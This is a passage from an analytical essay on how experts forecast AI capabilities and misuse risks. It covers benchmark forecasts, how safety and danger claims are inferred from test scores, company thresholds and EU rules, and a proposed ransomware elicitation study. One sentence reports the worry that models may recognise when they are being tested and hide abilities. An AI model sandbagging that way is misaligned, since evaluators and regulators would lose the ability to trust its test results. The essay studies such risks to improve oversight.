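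Most forecasters also expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there hasn't been one. They deserve some credit, because rapidly rising test scores could have led them to expect otherwise. But "no large change" is usually a safe forecast over such a short period.

However, the tournament's participants overestimated progress in climate technologies, which depend on companies building physical equipment. The median expert predicted that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median superforecaster predicted 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Similarly, in the Active Site trial, forecasters expected far more novices to succeed in the laboratory with AI than actually did, even though models had been scoring higher than forecast on written tests.

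Long-term forecasts of AI's effects are rising. The LEAP panel rated AI's likely importance by 2040 on the writer Nate Silver's scale, where level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, and level 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity. Among people who answered in both 2025 and 2026, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. This shows that they have become more impressed by AI, but not whether their new forecasts are better. An average importance rating also doesn't directly give the probability of a particular crime.

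### Which forecasts have been scored

Reviews that score forecasts early will tend to find that people expected too little progress, because a forecast that was too slow can be proven wrong before its target date, while one that was too fast can't be proven wrong until that date has passed. Suppose one person predicted in 2025 that AI would reach a certain score in 2030, and another predicted a breakthrough in 2028 that won't happen until 2040. If AI reaches the score by October 2026, a review written that month can count the first forecast as wrong, but no review can count the second until 2028 is over.

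The choice of questions probably has a similar effect. People tend to write forecasting questions about tests on which models still do badly but seem likely to improve, and AI companies may then work to raise those scores. Sarma and colleagues find that leading benchmarks often become saturated within two years of release, with models scoring close to the maximum. Forecasts about a random sample of human activities would include more tasks like folding laundry, on which AI improved more slowly than researchers expected in 2016.

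Most of the large misses also come from a few years when general-purpose language models improved quickly, which raised maths scores, programming scores and revenue alike. The 2016 survey covers an earlier period and more varied tasks, and overall its forecasts did not underestimate the pace of progress. The recent misses therefore justify expecting scores to rise faster than a typical panel predicts, but they don't establish a permanent bias that an analyst could correct by making every forecast date earlier.

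### From scores to harm

Superforecasters did worse than experts on the tournament's AI questions but appeared to do best at forecasting the laboratory trial. They could have got both results by tending to give low numbers, because test scores were higher than expected and novices were less successful than expected. If so, neither result is good evidence of how well superforecasters understand the link between an AI ability and its effects.

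An invented example shows why these are separate skills. Two forecasters both put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3% if AI can't match top virologists on a test. Ana thinks the risk would be 1.5% if AI could, and gives this a 90% chance of happening next year. Ben thinks the risk would be 0.4%, and gives it a 20% chance. Their overall estimates are:

Ana: 0.90 × 1.5% + 0.10 × 0.3% ≈ 1.4%

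Ben: 0.20 × 0.4% + 0.80 × 0.3% ≈ 0.3%

The model then matches the virologists. Ana forecast the test result much better than Ben, but the result doesn't show whether the risk is now 1.5% or 0.4%. Ben can accept that he was wrong about the model and still raise his estimate only to 0.4% without contradicting himself. If an analyst had used benchmark forecasts as seed questions, Ana's estimate would get more weight and the combined risk estimate would rise, even though nobody had learned anything new about epidemics.

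Ana might still deserve more weight if people who forecast AI well also tend to judge its dangers well. The tournament offers little support for this. Participants who were more accurate on short-term questions did not give consistently higher or lower estimates of long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. We can't tell from this whose risk estimates are right, because the long-term outcomes are unknown. Bridget Williams, writing about the tournament's biological questions with the Forecasting Research Institute, likewise says it is an open question whether superforecasters' skill on short-term questions carries over to longer-term ones.

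How well a test predicts practical ability also varies between fields. Todd expected a larger gap between solving hard maths problems with known answers and having new mathematical insights, but the gap turned out to be small, and AI went from doing well on FrontierMath to solving open problems. In biology, o3 matched top virologists on a written test but gave novices little measurable help in the laboratory. One likely reason is that a model can write a whole proof by itself, while a novice has to carry out its laboratory advice by hand. Writing an exploit seems closer to writing a proof, but extorting money from a company also depends on how the victims and the police respond. Someone who concludes from mathematics that high scores lead to real achievements could therefore be badly wrong about ransomware.

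Estimates of harm from a test result are conditional forecasts, which are harder to check than ordinary ones. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasting systems now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but that researchers still need to learn how far this success extends to conditional and other unusual questions. Human forecasters face the same problem, because once a model has passed a test, nobody can observe what would have happened that year if it had failed. An experiment such as the Active Site trial can provide that comparison for novices' success in a laboratory, but not for the number of epidemics.

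Few studies have asked for forecasts of this kind. In a pilot by METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute, eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters predicted how much AI progress would speed up, and how society would change, given hypothetical test results. METR explains that people still disagree significantly about what existing measurements of AI's ability to do AI research imply. Correctly forecasting the measurements would not resolve that disagreement.

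Waiting for outcomes hardly helps to test forecasts of rare disasters. If the annual risk of a major human-caused epidemic is 0.3%, the chance of ten years without one is about 97%. If the risk is 1.5%, the chance is still about 86%. Ten years without such an epidemic would therefore only slightly favour the lower estimate, and by then the AI models that the experts were asked about would be long out of date.

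## What an elicited estimate needs before it can support a safety claim

When developers or governments use a test result to decide whether to release an AI model, they usually rely on either the claim that a high score indicates a dangerous capability or the claim that a low score shows the model is safe. Halstead and Righetti point out that both inferences are currently hard to make because few published risk models connect test scores to harm. A test can also support one claim without supporting the other.

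### Two claims and the cost of getting them wrong

Suppose 20% of new models could seriously help criminals, and evaluators can choose between two invented hacking tests:

| | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models that pass | 90% | 40% |
| Harmless models that pass | 30% | 2% |
| Chance that a model is dangerous if it passes | 43% | 83% |
| Chance that a model is dangerous if it fails | 3% | 13% |

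When a test is so hard that most dangerous models fail it, passing is strong evidence of danger, but failing is weak evidence of safety. An easy test is better at showing safety than danger. Evaluators need to know how often harmless models score high to support a claim of danger, and how often dangerous models score low to support a claim of safety. Nobody has measured either rate for real models, so experts have to estimate both.

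The two mistakes also have different costs. A false alarm delays a useful product and may deprive defenders of a tool for finding flaws. A missed danger can lead to attacks, and a developer can't recall a model that people have downloaded. Suppose restricting a harmless model costs $1 billion in lost benefits, and releasing a dangerous one causes $20 billion in damage. Restricting a model is then the better choice if the chance that it is dangerous exceeds 1 in 21, or about 5%. With the easy test, the developer should restrict models that pass and release those that fail. With the hard test, the developer should restrict the model whether it passes or fails, so the test doesn't affect the decision.

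A safety claim also has to consider every plausible route to serious harm, whereas one workable route is enough to show danger. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* thought that many current risk models in effect give lower bounds, because they include only some of the ways harm could happen. A lower bound of $2 billion on the damage from an AI model is enough to show that the damage exceeds a $1 billion threshold, but a lower bound of $200 million doesn't show that it stays below the threshold.

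### Where people rely on these claims

AI companies mostly use capability thresholds to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards, according to *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers. Its members' cyber thresholds typically concern a model's ability to help people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks and its ability to carry out a whole attack without human help. Several companies require the help to be "significant", "meaningful" or "material", but the forum acknowledges that developers have to judge for themselves what these words mean. It also lists the link between test performance and risk as an open question. Google DeepMind's threshold refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale", so the company has to estimate harm to tell whether a model has reached it.

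Thresholds stated in dollars vary widely. California's SB 53 covers risks that could contribute to an event with more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. OpenAI tracks capabilities that could cause more than $100 billion in damage. Another worm like NotPetya, which cost about $10 billion, would exceed SB 53's dollar threshold but not OpenAI's. Halstead and Righetti think a worst-case version of NotPetya could have cost around $100 billion. They also note that estimating the damage doesn't settle how much is acceptable.

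The European Union's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to meet their obligations under the AI Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission could begin enforcing those obligations on 2 August 2026. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, companies that sign the code have to define tiers of risk and justify their criteria for accepting a risk. They also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier their existing models have reached. The estimate can be a probability distribution and can draw on surveys and aggregate forecasts. Since forecasters predicted a date years too late for the virology test, a company that uses such surveys should probably prepare for an earlier date than the median.

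Test scores can also reduce the scrutiny a model receives. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, companies that sign the code can skip independent external evaluation if they show that a model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, which depends partly on comparable benchmark performance. Fernandez Llorca, Eriksson and Gomez (2025), in a report for the EU, recommend reserving costly safety evaluations for models that exceed a capability threshold or are meant for high-risk uses. This saves money, but a dangerous model with a misleadingly low capability score might never undergo the safety evaluation that would reveal the danger.

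A third use is in safety cases, which argue that a system is safe by breaking that claim into smaller ones and giving evidence for each. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) used a variation of Delphi to estimate the probability that each claim was true. One claim was that the developer would take the system offline within a day if it stopped being safe. Anyone assessing that claim has to forecast whether executives would accept the cost, which no test of the model can show.

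Murray and colleagues note that high confidence in the main claim requires extremely high confidence in every claim that supports it. If a safety case depends on ten independent claims, each 95% likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true is only about 60%. For that chance to reach 99%, each claim would have to be 99.9% likely. Experts who struggle to distinguish 98% from 99.8% confidence can't provide that assurance by judgment alone.

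### What the argument assumes

Suppose a panel concludes that a model with a certain score would cause more than $1 billion in damage a year. This conclusion rests on four assumptions:

- The test measures the ability that evaluators think it measures.
- That ability removes a real bottleneck for attackers.
- The experts are accurate on questions like this one.
- The combined estimate preserves their uncertainty.

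A test score can misstate what a model can do. It may be high because the training data included the answers, which new, unpublished tasks can expose. It may be low because evaluators gave the model poor tools or too little computing time. To check for this, they can keep improving the tools and increasing the computing budget. If the score is still rising when they stop, it is only a lower bound on what the model can do. Workshop participants also worried that models might recognise when they are being tested. If a model then hides an ability, its low score is not evidence of safety.

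An elicited estimate needs to account for whether the tested ability removes a bottleneck for attackers. If attackers already succeed at a step 80% of the time, a model that performed the step perfectly could multiply their overall success rate by at most 1.25 (1 ÷ 0.80). If they succeed only 5% of the time, it could multiply that rate by up to 20. The best evidence of a bottleneck is a past case of its removal. For example, the leak of the US National Security Agency's exploits removed one before WannaCry and NotPetya. Halstead and Righetti think that espionage and attacks on critical infrastructure require a much broader set of abilities, so a test of exploit writing would be less informative about them.

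The leak also shows why a low score gives limited reassurance. The attackers got their exploits without developing them, so a model's inability to write exploits doesn't rule out a worm.

An elicited estimate needs to preserve uncertainty. Murray and colleagues want risk models to support claims with a stated confidence, such as 90% confidence that a model's expected annual damage exceeds $1 billion. Suppose four of eight experts are almost certain that the figure is about $300 million, and the other four are almost certain that it is about $3 billion. The average is $1.65 billion, but an equally weighted pool gives only about a 50% chance that the figure exceeds $1 billion. The panel therefore can't support a claim with 90% confidence in either direction.

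The panel's estimates could still be useful for other decisions. Workshop participants pointed out that two risk models may give different estimates of annual damage but the same answer about which safeguard would help most. A developer could then choose that safeguard, but could not use the shared answer to claim that the AI model is safe.

### Seed questions for AI misuse

The assumption about the experts' accuracy is the hardest to check. Analysts can compare a model of flood risk with flood records, but the catastrophes that AI risk models describe haven't happened. Halstead and Righetti add that many of their questions were conditional on invented test results, so nobody would score the answers and respondents had less reason to be careful. Analysts need other questions that require similar judgment and will have answers soon, and these could come from at least four sources.

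Experts can predict the results of unpublished uplift trials, including how many participants will complete each task with and without AI. Forecasters did this before the results of the laboratory trial came out. These questions are close to the target because they concern what people can do with a model rather than what the model can do alone. Workshop participants also suggested using randomised trials to check parts of a risk model.

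Small trials give noisy results. If 20% of people like the participants would succeed, the number who succeed in a group of 30 will be between 3 and 10 about 93% of the time. Even an expert who knew the true rate would need to give a wide interval for that number.

The bigger problem is that the answers to questions about one trial share causes. If the participants are less persistent than expected, most of the results may be lower than predicted. Calleo's formula implies that if every pair of seed questions has a correlation of at least 0.5, any number of them will count for no more than about seven independent ones. An analyst would therefore do better to ask three questions about each of four trials than 12 about one, but so few trials exist that this may take years.

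For seed questions about incidents, an analyst might ask experts how many ransomware attacks a national agency will report next quarter, or how long victims will take to detect intruders. These seeds are easy to find because new figures come out regularly. They also test for a common error. According to *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), experts may give too much weight to a recent, prominent failure. An expert who does so after a famous attack will probably predict too many incidents.

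Incident counts are a much worse test of whether an expert understands the effect of AI. Workshop participants noted that the usual databases of software flaws don't record AI's part in finding or exploiting them, even when other sources confirm it. Damage figures also differ greatly between sources. A seed question should therefore ask for the number that a named agency will publish, not the true number of attacks. Better data may become available, since CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that the Commission's AI Office has discussed using information about real-world use in risk assessments.

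Brokers advertise how much they will pay for exploits, code that breaks into popular phones and computers. If AI makes exploits easier to write, prices should fall, other things being equal. Experts could predict the price a particular broker will advertise on a given date.

But other things may not be equal, because defenders can use AI to repair flaws, which makes the remaining exploits scarcer and more valuable, and demand may also rise. Advertised prices may differ from what buyers pay. An expert who predicts prices well may understand this market without knowing whether a criminal gang could use the code. Prices therefore seem useful for a few seed questions in a study of worms, but not as the main basis for any expert's weight.

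To estimate how a benchmark result transfers to the field, the analyst gives the experts a model's benchmark score and asks them to predict its result on a more realistic test. For example, they might predict how many of ten attacks the model will complete on a simulated network before the security staff stop it, or how many genuine flaws it will find in a certain piece of software in a week.

These questions test the inference that divided the two groups in the Cybench pilot. Each new model or realistic test can supply more of them, so they are probably the best seed questions about hacking. But one general improvement in AI could make every answer higher than expected. Even a guarded simulation doesn't show what criminals will choose to do.

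Trials and transfer tests are relevant to attackers' chance of success, and incident counts are relevant to how often they attack. None of these sources shows which experts can estimate the damage from an attack worse than any in the past. An analyst could weight the experts separately for each part of a risk model, but each set of weights would then rest on fewer seed questions and depend more on luck.

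Accuracy on these seed questions is therefore good evidence of accuracy on similar questions, but weak evidence of accuracy on catastrophes. If an expert's intervals for trial results are repeatedly far too narrow, we have reason to distrust their narrow intervals for an epidemic. An expert who predicts the trials well has passed a relevant test, but could still be wrong about the epidemic by a factor of ten.

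No published study of AI misuse appears to have used performance weighting. SaferAI's simulation gives every expert the same chance of selection, GovAI and the Forecasting Research Institute report medians, and the Delphi study of AI risks averaged its panellists' answers. Parry and colleagues came closest by reporting separate risk estimates for the 15 people who had best predicted the laboratory trial. Using only the answers those 15 people gave after the trial would halve the median estimate, but nobody knows whether that would make it more accurate.

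### A study that researchers could run

If a government wants to know what a model's success on a guarded cyber range implies for ransomware, an independent organisation should run the elicitation study. Workshop participants thought that nobody should both provide services to a developer and audit that developer's risk model.

The panel estimates how many attacks an established ransomware group will attempt in a year, and how many of 100 attempts at British companies with more than 1,000 employees and a round-the-clock security team will succeed within 30 days. The experts answer for four situations. In one, the groups have only the AI models available when the panel meets. In the other three, the groups also have unrestricted access to a new model that completed none, five or all of ten runs on the range. Answers for both high and low scores let the analyst examine both claims.

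Current AI is a better baseline than no AI, because criminals already use it and attacks made without it will become harder to identify. The panel doesn't estimate damage per attack, which depends more on economics than on knowledge of hacking, as Halstead and Righetti argue about worms.

The panel has fourteen people in two groups of seven, about as many as can question one another properly. Each group has three people who investigate real break-ins, two specialists whom companies pay to attack their networks, one AI evaluator and one superforecaster. An engineer from the developer explains the test but gives no estimates. Two other specialists write and try out the seed questions.

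**Seeds.** Twenty seeds come from several sources, all with answers due within seven months:

| Source | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer tests | 7 | Of ten runs on a range that no model has yet attempted, how many will a named model complete? |
| Incident and response data | 6 | How many ransomware attacks will a national agency report for the next quarter? |
| Uplift trials | 5 | Of 30 volunteers with AI, how many will gain administrator control of a simulated company? |
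| Exploit prices | 2 | What will a named broker offer on 1 June for a particular type of exploit? |

The organisers record each seed question's source, period and type so that others can correct for links between the questions. Because of these links, the set may be equivalent to only about 12 independent questions. Cooke calculates that with ten independent questions, an expert whose 90% intervals contain the truth only 60% of the time has a 54% chance of scoring below 0.05. The study would therefore miss some badly overconfident experts.

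The experts first explain each question in their own words, then privately give 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles with their reasons. Half of them consider the weakest test result first and half the strongest, to show whether the order affects their answers. The groups then discuss the evidence separately, and everyone answers again in private. The seed questions go through the same two rounds as the target questions, so the scores measure how well the experts do after a discussion.

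With 28 questions, this should take two or three days, while SaferAI's method can require up to a month of part-time work from each expert for a single risk model.

The organisers announce beforehand that the main estimate will be an equally weighted pool of the experts' distributions. Once the answers to the seed questions are known, the organisers also calculate weights based on how well each expert answered those questions. These performance weights replace the equal weights only if they do better in cross-validation by a margin set in advance.

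**Reporting.** The elicitation report gives every expert's quantiles and reasons, the results for each group, and the pooled 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. It also shows how the estimate changes when the analyst leaves out one expert at a time. If leaving out one particular expert moves the result across the government's threshold, officials should know that before they act.

**Rescoring.** If the panel meets in February 2027, the organisers could commit to publishing the scores and any new weights by 1 October. The government may have to decide before then, using the equally weighted pool. The AI model may be out of date by October, but the scores will still help interpret the next model's results. Workshop participants thought that new evidence, such as a much more capable model or a new kind of attack, should also prompt an update.

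The trial's results can change the estimates as well as the weights. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* describes Bayesian methods that treat the experts' judgment as a starting point and revise it as test results arrive. Suppose the volunteers' true success rate is equally likely to be either 38% or 72%, the figures from the two Cybench groups. If 20 of the 30 volunteers succeed, the probability that the rate is 72% rises from 50% to about 99%.

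In a biology version, experts would estimate how many novices could complete harmless laboratory tasks that stand in for dangerous ones. The seed questions could come from separate trials or university laboratory courses. There would be no data comparable to quarterly ransomware figures, so the experts' estimates of how often people attempt attacks would remain largely untested.

### The case against numbers

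One objection to eliciting numerical estimates at all is false precision. Halstead and Righetti acknowledge that a number can make an estimate seem more certain than it is, and that people may give numerical estimates too much weight. An official may remember "23%" and forget that the experts' answers ranged from 2% to 70%. Workshop participants warned that adding detail to a risk model can worsen false precision when the data are poor.

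Probabilities may not be meaningful when experts disagree about how the harm would happen. If nobody can list the main routes to a disaster, a probability distribution over the known routes may be worthless. Governments can act without a probability estimate. The treaties against chemical and biological weapons ban them outright instead of setting an acceptable probability of harm, and the EU code recognises the precautionary principle for risks that can't be fully assessed with the available data.

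An estimate can also seem better supported than it is because it resembles figures from other fields. American aviation rules require failures that would prevent safe flight and landing to occur less than once per billion flight hours. Engineers can support such a figure with tests of individual parts and records from many flights. An AI risk estimate may look similar but rest on seven people's opinions after a two-hour workshop. Likewise, Cooke's 49 studies are evidence for panels that answer seed questions, so citing them doesn't support the estimates of a panel that answered none.

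Halstead and Righetti reply that the main alternative is qualitative judgment, which is also subject to bias. A developer who avoids numbers still has to judge the risk. In the earlier example, a developer who releases a model after it fails the hard test is treating the chance that it is dangerous as below 5% when, given the evidence, it is 13%. Nobody can see this mistake if the developer says only that the model showed no "significant" uplift, but if the developer writes down 4%, a critic can ask where the figure came from.

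This is a strong argument for writing the estimates down, but it doesn't show that officials will make better decisions with them. A stated number can still mislead someone who ignores the range around it. Halstead and Righetti therefore combine numerical ranges with verbal descriptions of confidence. Murray and colleagues describe another option, which is to report bands that span orders of magnitude. Bands discourage people from arguing over whether an estimate should be 23% or 25%, but they are less useful when a legal threshold falls in the middle of one.

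The objection about deep uncertainty is strongest when the experts' plausible estimates range from well below a threshold to well above it. An official would then do better to ask whether the developer could reverse the release, what would be lost by delaying it, and whether a trial could narrow the range of estimates in the meantime.
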